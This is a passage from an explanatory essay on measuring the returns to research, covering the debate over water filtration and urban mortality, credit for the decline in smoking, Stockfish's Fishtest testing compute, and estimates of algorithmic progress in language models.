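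The two teams still disagree about total mortality, mainly because of population figures. For 1910 to 1917, Cutler and Miller used published death rates, which relied on population estimates made before the 1920 census. For later years, they divided deaths by populations interpolated between censuses. Detroit's 1917 population was a little over 600,000 by the first method and over 800,000 by the second, so its death rate was either 1,894 or 1,405 per 100,000. Switching methods in 1918 creates a fall in Detroit's death rate that never happened. In other cities, such as Jersey City, the early population estimates were too high, so the early death rates were too low.

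Using interpolated populations throughout reduces the estimated effect of filtration on total mortality from about 15% to about 8%. Anderson and colleagues then correct the dates when filtration began, add 12 cities and extend the period to 1940. The estimate falls to between 2% and 4%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero and would explain only 8% to 14% of the fall in mortality.

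Cutler and Miller (2022), in *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts to the Decline in Urban Mortality*, still put filtration's share at 38%. They attribute much of the disagreement to population figures, for which ideal data are hard to find, and to how to treat years when a city filtered its water for only part of the year. Anderson and colleagues have the better case on population, because the census showed that several of the early estimates were badly wrong. Anderson, Charles and Rees (2022), in *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts to the Decline in Urban Mortality*, find that filtration cut infant mortality by 11% to 12%, and that chlorination, sewage treatment and milk standards had no visible effect. They suggest better nutrition and living conditions as the main causes of the decline, but call this an educated guess.

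By a rough calculation, removing 38% from the early gains in life expectancy leaves 2.4 years per decade, compared with 1.8 after 1950, so progress slowed by a factor of only 1.3. Removing 8% to 14% leaves a slowdown by a factor of 1.8 to 1.9. The larger estimate would eliminate most of the slowdown, though results from a few cities may not hold for the whole country. If nutrition caused the rest of the early decline in mortality, as Anderson and colleagues suspect, subtracting its contribution too would shrink the slowdown further.

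### When research works through behaviour

Research contributed to some of the gains from public health and behaviour, so subtracting those gains leaves out part of its effect. People filtered water partly because scientists had found that it carried disease, and many gave up smoking because research in the 1950s had linked it to lung cancer. The US Surgeon General's report of 1964 gave that finding official backing. Governments then raised taxes, restricted advertising and banned smoking in many places. Goddard and colleagues compare actual smoking with habits before the report, so their figure for tobacco control combines the effects of the information and of the government measures that followed.

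The numerator for these five cancers therefore depends heavily on what counts as a result of research:

| What counts as a result of research | Deaths averted | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| New treatments only | 1.2 million | 20% |
| Treatments and screening | 2.6 million | 43% |
| Treatments, screening and less smoking | 5.9 million | 100% |

Measured research productivity is five times as high on the broadest definition as on the narrowest.

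Any figure in between requires a judgment about smoking. Suppose that discovering the danger of smoking would have prevented 40 deaths on its own, taxes and campaigns 10 on their own, and both together 100. (Governments taxed tobacco for revenue even before anyone knew the danger.) Research gets credit for preventing 40 deaths if we count it first and 90 (100 − 10) if we count it last. The average of the two, the Shapley value, is 65. No study has estimated the actual numbers for the United States.

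Crediting research with the whole fall in smoking also changes the trend in measured research productivity. Smoking affects death rates over decades, so the gains arrive long after the discovery that smoking is harmful and make current researchers look more productive than they are. Once few people smoke, the gains stop, and productivity appears to collapse even though research itself has not changed. Excluding smoking avoids this distortion, but it leaves out one of the most valuable discoveries in medicine.

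The research counted in the denominator needs to match the gains counted in the numerator. The studies that linked smoking to cancer were observational, so a count of all cancer papers includes research of this kind but a count of clinical trials does not. Bloom and colleagues' per-trial results for heart disease therefore divide a gain that includes the effects of less smoking and better diets by research that mostly tested treatments. Counting only the deaths prevented by treatment would match the trials better and cut the measured level of research productivity by about half.

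## Chess engines: programmers and testing compute

Unlike death rates, a chess program's strength on a given computer and time limit can improve only if someone improves its software. Stockfish, a free, open-source program, also has public records of much of the work behind its improvements. Hardware still affects its progress, because the programmers need computers to test their ideas.

### Measuring progress on a fixed computer

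A chess program, or engine, searches through possible moves and scores the positions it reaches. Its strength is measured in Elo points, a scale on which a player with a 100-point lead scores about 64% against the weaker player. An engine plays better with more thinking time, so a gain in strength can be expressed as the extra thinking time that would produce it. If a new version matches the old one's strength in half the time, its software efficiency has doubled.

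Erdil and colleagues convert one into the other with

efficiency gain = e^(Elo gain ÷ 143)

so 99 points count as a doubling. By this measure Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year in the decade after 2013.

The constant of 143 matches a rule in *Useful data*, a page of measurements by Stockfish's developers, that 1% more speed is worth 1.43 Elo points in games of about one minute per player. The rule is meant for speedups below about 5%, and the value of extra time has fallen. In five-second games, 20% more time was worth 38 points to version 7 (2016) but only 25 to version 15 (2022), so the same Elo gain represents more progress in a recent version than in an old one.

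The developers also measured time directly, by giving version 14 (2021) longer to think until it played as well as version 17 (2024). Version 14 needed about 6 times as long when version 17 had ten seconds per game, and 16 times as long when version 17 had a minute. The formula gives a factor of about 3 in both cases. That implies efficiency grew 36% a year between the two versions, a marked slowdown, while the direct comparison implies 56% a year in ten-second games and 87% in one-minute games.

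The choice of computer has some influence on the measured gain, even when the old and new versions run on the same one. The Stockfish developers adapted version 18 to the instructions that modern processors offer, so a modern processor suits the new code better than the old. A test on a processor from 2013 might show a smaller gain.

### Testing compute as research capital

Most changes to Stockfish are too small for a programmer to judge from a few games. Since 2013 the project has tested them with Fishtest, which runs on volunteers' computers. These download the current engine and the modified one, play the two against each other and send back the results (*Welcome to Fishtest*). The Stockfish developers called Fishtest the big news of the version 3 release, ahead of any gain in strength.

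Stockfish's *Creating my first test* sets out the usual procedure:

1. The two versions play games with 10 seconds per player, plus a tenth of a second per move.
2. If the change passes, they play again with 60 seconds per player, plus 0.6 seconds per move.
3. If it passes again, the project's maintainers review the code and may still reject it.

Neither stage has a fixed number of games. After each batch, Fishtest compares how likely the results would be if the change were useful with how likely they would be if it were not. With a 5% chance of error in each direction, it stops when one is about 19 times the other. Bad changes usually fail quickly, while borderline ones need many more games.

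Measuring small gains takes a very large number of games. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a match of 60,000 games that measured a gain of 93 points to within about 2 points either way. Halving that margin would take about 240,000 games. A change worth a single point has roughly an even chance of passing the long stage, so the project routinely looks for effects smaller than that match's margin of error.

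The donated computers are research capital. Programmers need them to know which changes to keep, but they are not part of the engine that users download. They also automate some of the programmers' work. After a programmer chooses a number in the code to tune, Fishtest plays two-game matches between a slightly higher and a slightly lower value, moves the number towards the winner, and repeats this thousands of times.

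Programmers share the same machines, so the project asks them not to run too many tests at once. If the supply of computers stopped growing, extra programmers would partly lengthen the queue for tests. The Stockfish developers call reliable testing resources "key for the progress of the engine" in the notes for version 17.1.

### Growth in people and in testing

According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Stockfish had 162 developers and 1,130 testers (people who donate computer time) in June 2018. By July 2024 there were 2,226 testers, and the wiki lists 196 further code authors up to version 15.1, released in December 2022. The number of tests completed each day grew much faster, at 23% a year in Erdil and colleagues' data.

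The table divides the 55% growth in software efficiency by the growth of each input to get a simple estimate of r.

| Input counted | Growth per year | Simple estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | about 4% | about 13 |
| Testers | about 11% | about 5 |
| Tests completed per day | 23% | 2.4 |

The first two rows are rough because they cover shorter periods than the third, the two counts of programmers may use different definitions, and running totals of contributors are a poor measure of how many are active. Still, counting only programmers would give an r about five times as high as counting tests, because it would credit the effect of increased testing to programmers.

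The number of tests per day is a better measure of research effort because each test combines a programmer's idea with computing time. But it counts a bad idea that fails quickly the same as a marginal one that takes many times as many games. If the remaining improvements are getting smaller, each test needs more games, and computing has grown faster than the number of tests.

### Erdil and colleagues' estimate for Stockfish

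Erdil and colleagues fit a version of the Jones law with random variation and occasional large jumps to 255 measurements of Stockfish's efficiency and daily counts of tests. They estimate that λ is 0.39, so doubling the number of tests would speed up progress by about 31%. They estimate that β is 0.48, so each doubling of the engine's efficiency would slow progress by about 28%.

These values give an r of about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15 and a 95% range of roughly 0.5 to 1.1. In the simplest models, fully automated research would speed itself up if r were above 1, which is within this range.

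The simple ratio of 2.4 is about three times the estimated r of 0.83 because it assumes that progress has already settled at its long-run pace. With tests growing 23% a year, an r of 0.83 implies a long-run pace of only about 19% a year. Stockfish improved at 55% a year because it was still far below the level that so much testing could eventually support. By these estimates, its progress would take many years to slow to the long-run rate.

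The estimate of r also depends on the conversion from Elo to time. In ten-second games, 1% more speed is worth 2.1 points rather than 1.43. Using 2.1 throughout would shrink every efficiency gain and reduce r to about 0.56. Extra time is worth fewer points in later versions, and allowing for this would raise r because it would make estimated recent progress faster. The estimate is therefore more uncertain than its standard error implies.

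### Whether research effort explains progress at all

Stockfish's record fits better with research effort in the model than without it (λ = 0), a test that many of Erdil and colleagues' cases fail. If testing had no effect, a result this strong would occur only about 4 times in 1,000.

Erdil and colleagues also fit both models to the first 80% of the record and used them to predict the rest. The actual outcome was about 16 times as likely under the model with testing as under the model without it, which they consider only a slight advantage. They chose the 80% cut so that the fitting data would include the large jump of 2020, because with an earlier cut the comparison would have depended mainly on which model happened to allow for bigger jumps.

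The same test is inconclusive for the American economy. Using Bloom and colleagues' data for 1948 to 2014, Erdil and colleagues estimate an r of about 0.25, but if research had no effect, a result at least this favourable to one would still occur about 13% of the time. TFP and the number of researchers both rose so steadily that their correlation is 0.974. The 67 years of data are only about as useful for telling λ and β apart as three independent observations. They fit a model in which a growing number of researchers work on increasingly hard ideas, but they also fit one in which productivity grows 1.4% a year whatever researchers do.

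Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who believes more researchers raised American productivity must have other reasons for believing it. That is fair, but research could still have an effect, since so little independent variation could easily hide one. The answer is clearer for chess because testing and progress both grew unevenly.

Even in chess, the direction of causation is uncertain. Volunteers may donate more computer time, and programmers may submit more ideas, when the engine is improving quickly. The usual remedy is to find something that changed the amount of testing for reasons unrelated to how fast the engine was improving, but Erdil and colleagues could not find a suitable example.

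### Other kinds of software

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years. They started from a wide range of possible values for r (median 1, 90% range 0.03 to 37.5) and narrowed it using that average and the number of people publishing papers in the field.

| Software | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
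| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimization) | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

With one observation per field, nobody can check whether the model fits. The highest estimate is especially weak. It rests on a study that found better solvers had contributed at least as much as better hardware. Erdil and colleagues turned that finding into a doubling time by assuming that hardware doubles in speed every two years.

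All four estimates leave out equipment. Erdil and colleagues warn that a study of software efficiency may miss the contribution of growing computing power for experiments, and counts of authors don't measure that computing power. Where it grew faster than the number of authors, the estimate of r is too high, just as omitting research capital inflates r for a whole economy. The chess estimate is less exposed to this error because it counts tests.

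Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity*, a summary of the survey, gives the chess estimate the most weight. It also notes that software and hardware have improved at similar rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers try more complicated algorithms.

### The neural network of 2020

For years Stockfish scored positions with rules that experts wrote by hand and tuned on Fishtest. In August 2020 the project added a small neural network that learned to score positions from millions of examples. Its design, called NNUE, is fast on ordinary processors because a typical move changes only part of the calculation and the engine reuses the rest. Without this reuse, a 2023 version ran 46% slower and lost about 68 points.

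The network added about 93 points in the developers' first large match, nearly a doubling of efficiency by Erdil and colleagues' formula. The Computer Chess Index (2026), which rates each release on the same processor, shows that version 12, the first with the network, gained 168 points in short games and 90 in very long ones. In the developers' five-second tournaments, version 12 accounted for 28% to 33% of the total gain from version 7 to version 15.

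The idea came from outside the project. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Stockfish NNUE*, Yu Nasu introduced the design in 2018 for programs that play shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and Hisayori Noda brought it to Stockfish. Fishtest's records include none of the earlier shogi research, so dividing the whole gain by the number of Stockfish tests overstates how productive those tests were. Excluding the gain would also be wrong, because Stockfish's contributors adapted the design, trained networks and changed Fishtest to test them, and the shogi programs had used a search based on Stockfish's.

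The 93-point jump alone has a limited effect on the average. Removing it from a decade of progress would lower efficiency growth from 55% to about 49% a year, and the simple estimate of r from 2.4 to 2.1. Erdil and colleagues' preferred estimate should be less sensitive to the jump, because their model treats large jumps as rare luck.

The network continued to affect progress after 2020, however. In the five-second tournaments, Stockfish gained about 57 points a year between versions 7 and 11, and about 137 a year between versions 12 and 15. The imported idea had given the programmers new improvements to find. If it also attracted more testing, the model's estimate of the gains from testing would include some of the faster progress that came from the network.

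Since then, Stockfish has also depended on another project's computing. Leela Chess Zero, a rival engine that runs on graphics chips, publishes data that the Stockfish developers call "essential" for training their networks. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, came with a training system that could use more than 100 billion positions scored by Leela. For version 19, the developers used hundreds of billions. A count of Fishtest's tests leaves out the computing that produced those scores and the work of the people who built Leela.

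## Language models from 2012 to 2023: separating algorithms from compute

Two versions of a chess engine can play each other on the same computer, so any difference in strength comes from the software. Language models are harder to compare because a newer model was usually trained with much more compute as well as better methods. To measure how much the methods have improved, researchers must first estimate how much of the improvement came from the extra compute.

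*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to separate algorithmic progress from growth in compute. It estimates that between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance halved every eight or nine months. Some forecasts of AI progress still use this figure, although later work has revised it and raised doubts about what it measures.

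### Scaling laws

A language model predicts the next piece of text, called a token, which is usually a word or part of a word. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts to improve the predictions. Researchers measure the model's error by its loss, which is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that came next. They often convert the loss into perplexity, which is e^loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

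Loss falls predictably as models get more parameters and more training text, and the equations that describe the fall are called scaling laws. Ho and colleagues start from one that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind published in 2022:

loss = floor + a/N^p + b/D^q

- N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data.
- The floor is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly.
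- a and b are constants that set the scale, while p and q determine how fast the error falls.

If q is 0.37, each doubling of the training data cuts the last term by 23%. Because the terms are added together, no amount of data can make up for having too few parameters. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so doubling both the parameters and the data quadruples the compute.

### Measuring effective compute

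Ho and colleagues assume that better methods have the same effect as extra parameters or extra data. After t years of progress,

effective parameters = N × e^(gt)

effective data = D × e^(ht)

where g and h are the yearly rates of improvement. Putting these into the scaling law in place of N and D gives an equation that they can fit to real models. Effective compute, meaning physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, then grows at the rate g + h for a fixed amount of physical compute. The compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/(g + h) years.

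They make the strong assumptions that progress runs at a constant rate, is the same for every laboratory at a given date, and helps small models as much as large ones. They also apply the scaling law to older kinds of neural network, although Hoffmann and colleagues derived it for transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. Because their data are too noisy to estimate the floor, they set it to zero.

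The data come from about 200 papers reporting how well models predict text from Wikipedia or from the Penn Treebank, an older collection used to test language models. Ho and colleagues tested another 25 models themselves. Of more than 400 models, 231 had a known date, size, amount of training data and perplexity. The researchers tried about 90 versions of the equation. They tested each version by leaving out one model at a time, fitting the equation to the rest and predicting the missing result. Their preferred version explains about 91% of the variation in the results left out.

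| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| p, the effect of more parameters | 0.068 | 0.045 to 0.127 |
| Yearly fall in the parameter term | 0.004 | −0.058 to 0.032 |
| q, the effect of more data | 0.040 | 0.023 to 0.062 |
| Yearly fall in the data term | 0.036 | −0.002 to 0.080 |

Dividing each yearly fall by the exponent above it gives g = 0.06 and h = 0.9. Their sum, 0.96, implies that compute requirements halve every 8.7 months. When Ho and colleagues resampled their data 100 times, the median halving time was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

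Neither of the yearly falls is distinguishable from zero on its own. When one was high in the resampled data, the other tended to be low, so their combined effect varied much less than either. The results therefore support the conclusion that models needed less compute, but they don't establish whether the reduction came from better use of parameters or of data.

A halving time of 8.4 months means that the compute needed to reach the same performance falls by a factor of 2.7 each year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. Ho and colleagues extrapolate a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but the slow end of their interval, compounded over those nine years, would give about 190-fold and the fast end about 17 million-fold. They point out that their data contain no direct example of even a 10,000-fold gain.

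They also tried a simpler check, tracking the compute used by successive models that roughly matched a well-known older one. They estimated that this compute halved every 6 to 15 months, depending on which older model they chose, but each estimate was based on only a few models.

In the version that Ho and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference later in 2024, the preferred equation now gives 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3. Pooling the different versions of the equation gives 7.5 months, with a range of 1.7 to 22.5, which is equivalent to a gain of between 1.4-fold and 130-fold per year. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the fast end of that range.

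### Why size and date are hard to tell apart

Newer models are usually bigger, so it is hard to separate the effect of compute from the effect of better methods. Suppose that each year's models use four times the compute of the previous year's and have a 6% lower loss. At least two explanations fit this record equally well. Quadrupling the compute may cut the loss by 5% and better methods by 1%, in which case a year of better methods is worth a fifth of a quadrupling, or about 1.3 times the compute. Alternatively, the compute may cut the loss by 2% and the methods by 4%, in which case a year of better methods is worth two quadruplings, or 16 times the compute.

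Separating the effects of algorithms and compute requires models of unusual size for their date, such as a small model from 2022 or a very large one from 2016. Such models are scarce, and the recent small ones may be misleading. Commenters on *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a forum post about an earlier image recognition study that used the same approach, noted that techniques for training large models often work poorly at small scale. Few researchers try to get the best out of small models, so compute can look more important than it is.

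Developers also know how good their methods are when they decide how much compute to use. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows that this can bias the estimate either way. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the equation attributes some of the methods' effect to data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If laboratories with worse methods compensate by using more data, the equation underestimates the effect of data and overestimates algorithmic progress.

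Whitfill simulated both cases using the dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study, with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between dataset size and the quality of a laboratory's methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact sizes of these errors depend on how much variation between laboratories Whitfill assumed.

Whitfill also roughly estimates the size of the error. Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the methods fixed give a q of about 0.37, compared with Ho and colleagues' estimate of 0.04. Dividing the yearly trend by 0.37 instead of 0.04 would make the estimated rate of algorithmic progress about nine times slower.

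That calculation can't be right as it stands, because it leaves the yearly trend unchanged, and any version of the equation has to account for the same overall fall in loss. If q were 0.37, datasets growing by just 12% a year would explain the whole decline in Whitfill's simplified equation. Datasets grew much faster than that, so the algorithms would have had to get worse.

Much of the gap between the two values of q may come from the floor, because the experimental value describes how fast the part of the loss above the floor shrinks. Ho and colleagues' value describes the whole loss, which falls by a smaller percentage. They doubt this explanation because adding a floor to their equation hardly changed the exponents, but the estimated floor was about zero, so this check is weak evidence. Whitfill's general objection holds whatever the size of the bias. Anson Ho, one of the 2024 study's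 lead authors, calls it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026).

### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

Even a perfectly estimated equation would leave a problem familiar from seed and fertilizer: the benefit of better methods depends on how much compute they have to work with. Suppose that the equation predicts these perplexities:

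| | Little compute | Much compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old methods | 100 | 50 |
| New methods | 70 | 40 |

Perplexity fell by 60 points, from 100 to 40. If we add the compute first, it accounts for 50 points of the fall and the new methods for 10. If we change the methods first, each accounts for 30. Averaging the two orders gives the Shapley values, which are 40 points for compute, or two thirds of the fall, and 20 for methods.

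Nobody has trained a model with 2012 methods on 2021 levels of compute. That entry in the table is an estimate from the equation, and all of its uncertainty carries over to the split of credit between algorithms and compute.

Ho and colleagues divide the improvement between models among four causes: the number of parameters, the amount of data, and the efficiency with which models use each of them. These causes can be ordered in 24 ways. They compare pairs of models, and the next table shows the combined share of the improvement due to the two kinds of efficiency. Recurrent networks, including an improved type called the LSTM, were the main design before the transformer. OpenAI made GPT-2 and GPT-3, and DeepMind made Gopher.

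| Models compared | Share due to algorithms, first version | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 recurrent network to 2016 LSTM | 41% | 44% |
| 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3 | 19% | 24% |
| 2018 transformer to GPT-2 | 5% | 5% |
| 2018 transformer to Gopher | 13% | 13% |

From these results, Ho and colleagues attribute 60–95% of performance gains to scaling up compute and 5–40% to algorithms. The ranges show how much the split varies between pairs of models, and are not margins of error. The published version describes the shares as illustrative only.

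Algorithms account for a larger share of progress when it is measured by growth in effective compute. Physical compute grew about a million-fold between 2014 and 2023, alongside the estimated 22,000-fold gain from algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms contributed 42% of the combined growth. The two measures differ partly because nearly all the estimated algorithmic progress is in the use of data. In the fitted equation, doubling the effective data lowers the data term by 2.7%, while doubling the parameters lowers the parameter term by 4.6%. A gain in effective compute that comes through data therefore reduces perplexity less than one that comes through parameters.

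### The value of the transformer

Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017. To estimate its value, Ho and colleagues added a factor to their equation that lowers the loss of every transformer by the same percentage, and the best fit was 4.6%. They then calculated that an older design would need 7.2 times as much compute to reduce its loss by that percentage, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7. The published version of the paper gives 9.6 times, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5.

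On a logarithmic scale, a sevenfold gain is about a fifth of the 22,000-fold total, or nearly two years of progress at the average rate. The transformer may have contributed more than that if it also made using much more compute practical.

Loss falls very slowly as compute grows, so a 4.6% change in loss can correspond to a large change in compute. By the same conversion, a 1% change in loss corresponds to about 1.5 times the compute. Small inconsistencies in how researchers measured loss therefore cause large errors in estimates of algorithmic progress.

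Much of the evidence for a trend in algorithmic progress also comes from transformer models. When Ho and colleagues fitted their equation only to the other models, about half of their data, they could no longer tell whether there had been any algorithmic progress.

### What the trend contains besides new ideas

The estimated trend is a remainder, like TFP. It includes everything that lowered the loss over time apart from the number of parameters and the amount of data. Better algorithms are one part of it, and Ho and colleagues discuss several others:

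- Changes in how researchers prepare text. Splitting rare words into parts lowered one model's perplexity by about 30%, with the design otherwise the same. Since a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, a one-time change like this could look like more than three years of progress. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it may exaggerate algorithmic progress from around OpenAI's first GPT model onwards, though allowing for the size of each model's vocabulary hardly changed their estimate.
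- Training text that resembles the test. Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to a training set, while keeping its size the same, cut a model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles from 8.27 to 5.59.
- Longer context. Newer models can take more of the preceding text into account. By a rough calculation, this reduced loss each year by 10% to 60% as much as the whole measured trend.
- Repeated training on the same text. Depending on how they counted repeated passes through the data, the median halving time ranged from 3.5 to 9.2 months.
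- Better data. The equation can't distinguish better data from better use of the same data.

An old idea can also keep adding to the trend if it works better in larger models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, gives a hypothetical example in which developers switch to transformers in 2018 and then only make them bigger. If the transformer's advantage over older designs is ten times as large at the scale of 2025, the method would record a further tenfold gain in algorithms after 2018, although nobody had improved them. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this experimentally in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and concluded that most of the measured gain may have come this way.

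The trend also leaves out some real progress. It covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, not the later training that teaches it to follow instructions or reason through a problem. It also excludes gains from software that makes fuller use of chips, because Ho and colleagues count the arithmetic operations in a training run, not its time or cost.

### Estimates since 2024

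Later studies have used broader measures of performance than text prediction. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They also had a better way to separate the effects of size and date, because Meta trained each generation of its LLaMA models in several sizes with the same methods and data. Differences within a generation therefore show the effect of compute alone.

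On average, capability rose 0.168 points for each unit rise in the natural logarithm of compute. The most capable models also improved by 0.297 points a year beyond what compute accounted for. Efficiency therefore rose by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

Dividing by such a small slope means that small errors in the slope change the result a lot. The first two generations of LLaMA give fivefold and fourfold gains, LLaMA 3.1 gives twentyfold, and the overall range is 1 to 50. Each slope comes from only four models. The method also assumes that compute has the same effect in every other developer's models.

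Another approach is to measure how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI, fits a line for each level and combines the slopes. The weighted average is 60-fold a year, but Ho's newsletter for Epoch AI gives the median as 16-fold. A commenter on a copy of the post objected that the result depends heavily on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Matching an inefficient model with less compute is easier than improving on the best methods.

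Estimates of algorithmic progress based on a single pair of models can be absurd. According to Ho's newsletter, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, efficiency would improve 244 million-fold in a year.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024), with the interval recalculated on updated data | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
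| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI (2025), overall judgment | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Anson Ho's best guess (2026) | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The 2024 figure covers pre-training up to 2023, while Ho's guess covers all of training in recent models. A rise from 3-fold to 10-fold could therefore mean that progress sped up, that the earlier figure was too low, or that later training stages improved faster than pre-training.

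Using a 10-fold yearly gain instead of a 3-fold one roughly doubles r, the returns to research effort. But Ho now thinks that much of the measured gain came from better data and from using a few older ideas at larger scale. If so, crediting all of the gain to research effort makes r too high, and progress would slow if training compute stopped growing, even with as many researchers as before.

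## Rebuilding old language models: gains that depend on scale

The estimate that algorithms made language models 22,000 times more efficient comes from a regression. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the same gain by experiment, training old and new kinds of model, swapping individual components and measuring how much compute each change saved. If a steady stream of better methods produced the gain, the savings multiplied together should be close to 22,000.

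There is reason to doubt that design changes alone could make language models ten times as efficient each year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and Epoch AI points out that their designs are not very different. Yet at that rate, the later model would be about a million times as efficient as the earlier one.

### Swapping components in small models

Gundlach and colleagues measure the value of a new method by

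compute-equivalent gain = compute the old method needs to reach a given loss ÷ compute the new method needs

The old method is an LSTM, a recurrent network, in a form available in 2012. The new one is a transformer with the usual modern refinements. A third model, the "Retro Transformer", is a transformer with four refinements from after 2017 undone. These concern how the network keeps its internal numbers in a steady range, marks the order of tokens, transforms the numbers within each layer, and slows its learning towards the end of training.

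On web text, at about 10^15 arithmetic operations, the modern transformer was 6.28 times as efficient as the LSTM and the Retro Transformer was 4.69 times as efficient. The four refinements together therefore improved efficiency by a factor of only 1.3. Multiplying their separate effects would have given about 3.5, according to *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), an article from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. So the refinements' effects overlap, and multiplying the gains from one-at-a-time ablations overstates the total.

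The best single changes in these tests, such as using Adam, a popular rule for adjusting a model's parameters, gave gains of about twofold, and none reached fourfold.

For changes they did not test, Gundlach and colleagues used published estimates:

- a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only part of the network
- about 3 for better training data
- about 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens

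Together with the 6.28, that makes a gain of about 60. Something worth a further factor of more than 350 is missing.

### Why the advantage grows with compute

The measured efficiency gain depends on the size of the experiment. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers in eight sizes, from 1.6 million parameters up to 11 million for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers. At a loss that takes a transformer about 3 × 10^16 operations to reach, the LSTM was 26 times less efficient, up from 6 times at a smaller scale. But the modern and Retro Transformers improved with compute at nearly the same rate.

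For each design they fitted the curve

loss = floor + a/C^α

where C is training compute, a sets the scale and α is how fast the error shrinks. The floor, which they set at 1.9, is the same for both designs. The transformer's α was 0.094 and the LSTM's was smaller. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the LSTM's compute gives

transformer's advantage = constant × C^(α of transformer ÷ α of LSTM − 1)

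Here C is the compute the transformer uses. If the two values of α are equal, the power is zero and the advantage is the same at every scale. If the transformer's α is 1.4 times the LSTM's, the advantage grows as C^0.4, so ten times the compute makes the advantage 2.5 times as large. Gundlach and colleagues' figures imply a power close to 0.4.

A transformer with an α of 0.098 gains more from extra compute than an LSTM with an α of 0.07. If both get 10,000 times as much compute, the transformer's error above the floor falls 59% and the LSTM's falls 48%. The LSTM would need about 400,000 times as much compute (10,000^1.4) to match the transformer's improvement. If the transformer had a sixfold compute advantage at 10^15 operations, that advantage would therefore grow 40-fold, to about 240-fold, and another 10,000-fold increase in compute would multiply it by 40 again.

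| Transformer's compute (operations) | Compute an LSTM needs to match it | Transformer's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 6 × 10^15 | 6 |
| 10^19 | 2.4 × 10^21 | 240 |
| 10^23 | 9.5 × 10^26 | 9,500 |

The transformer is the same in the top and bottom rows. It would have been a useful improvement for a laboratory with only small computers and indispensable for one with very large computers.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate their own curves in the same way. They estimate that the transformer's advantage was 91-fold for the largest training runs of 2017. For 2023, they assume a frontier run of 1.3 × 10^22 operations and estimate a 725-fold advantage. That estimate is for a transformer whose developers still divided compute badly between parameters and data. They calculate that correcting the division adds a factor of 3.7, based on the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and without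 training any models. The gain from this correction also grows with scale, at least for large runs.

### Counting the gain in doublings

Including a factor of 2.6 for improvements that do not depend on scale, the reconstructed total is about 6,930, less than a third of 22,000. But because savings multiply, it is more natural to compare the totals by how many times efficiency doubled.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings |
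|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 725 | 9.5 |
| Better division between parameters and data | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Improvements that do not depend on scale | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Reconstructed total | 6,930 | 12.8 |
| Regression estimate | 22,000 | 14.4 |

The reconstruction reaches 12.8 of the 14.4 doublings, or 88%. The missing factor of about 3 is less than two doublings. Counting doublings is right for comparing rates of progress, since a constant yearly rate adds the same number every year. But if a developer budgeted for a 22,000-fold saving and got a 6,930-fold one, the training run would cost about three times as much as planned.

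The two changes that depend on scale account for 11.4 of the reconstruction's 12.8 doublings, or 89%. The 88% figure instead measures how close the reconstruction comes to the target.

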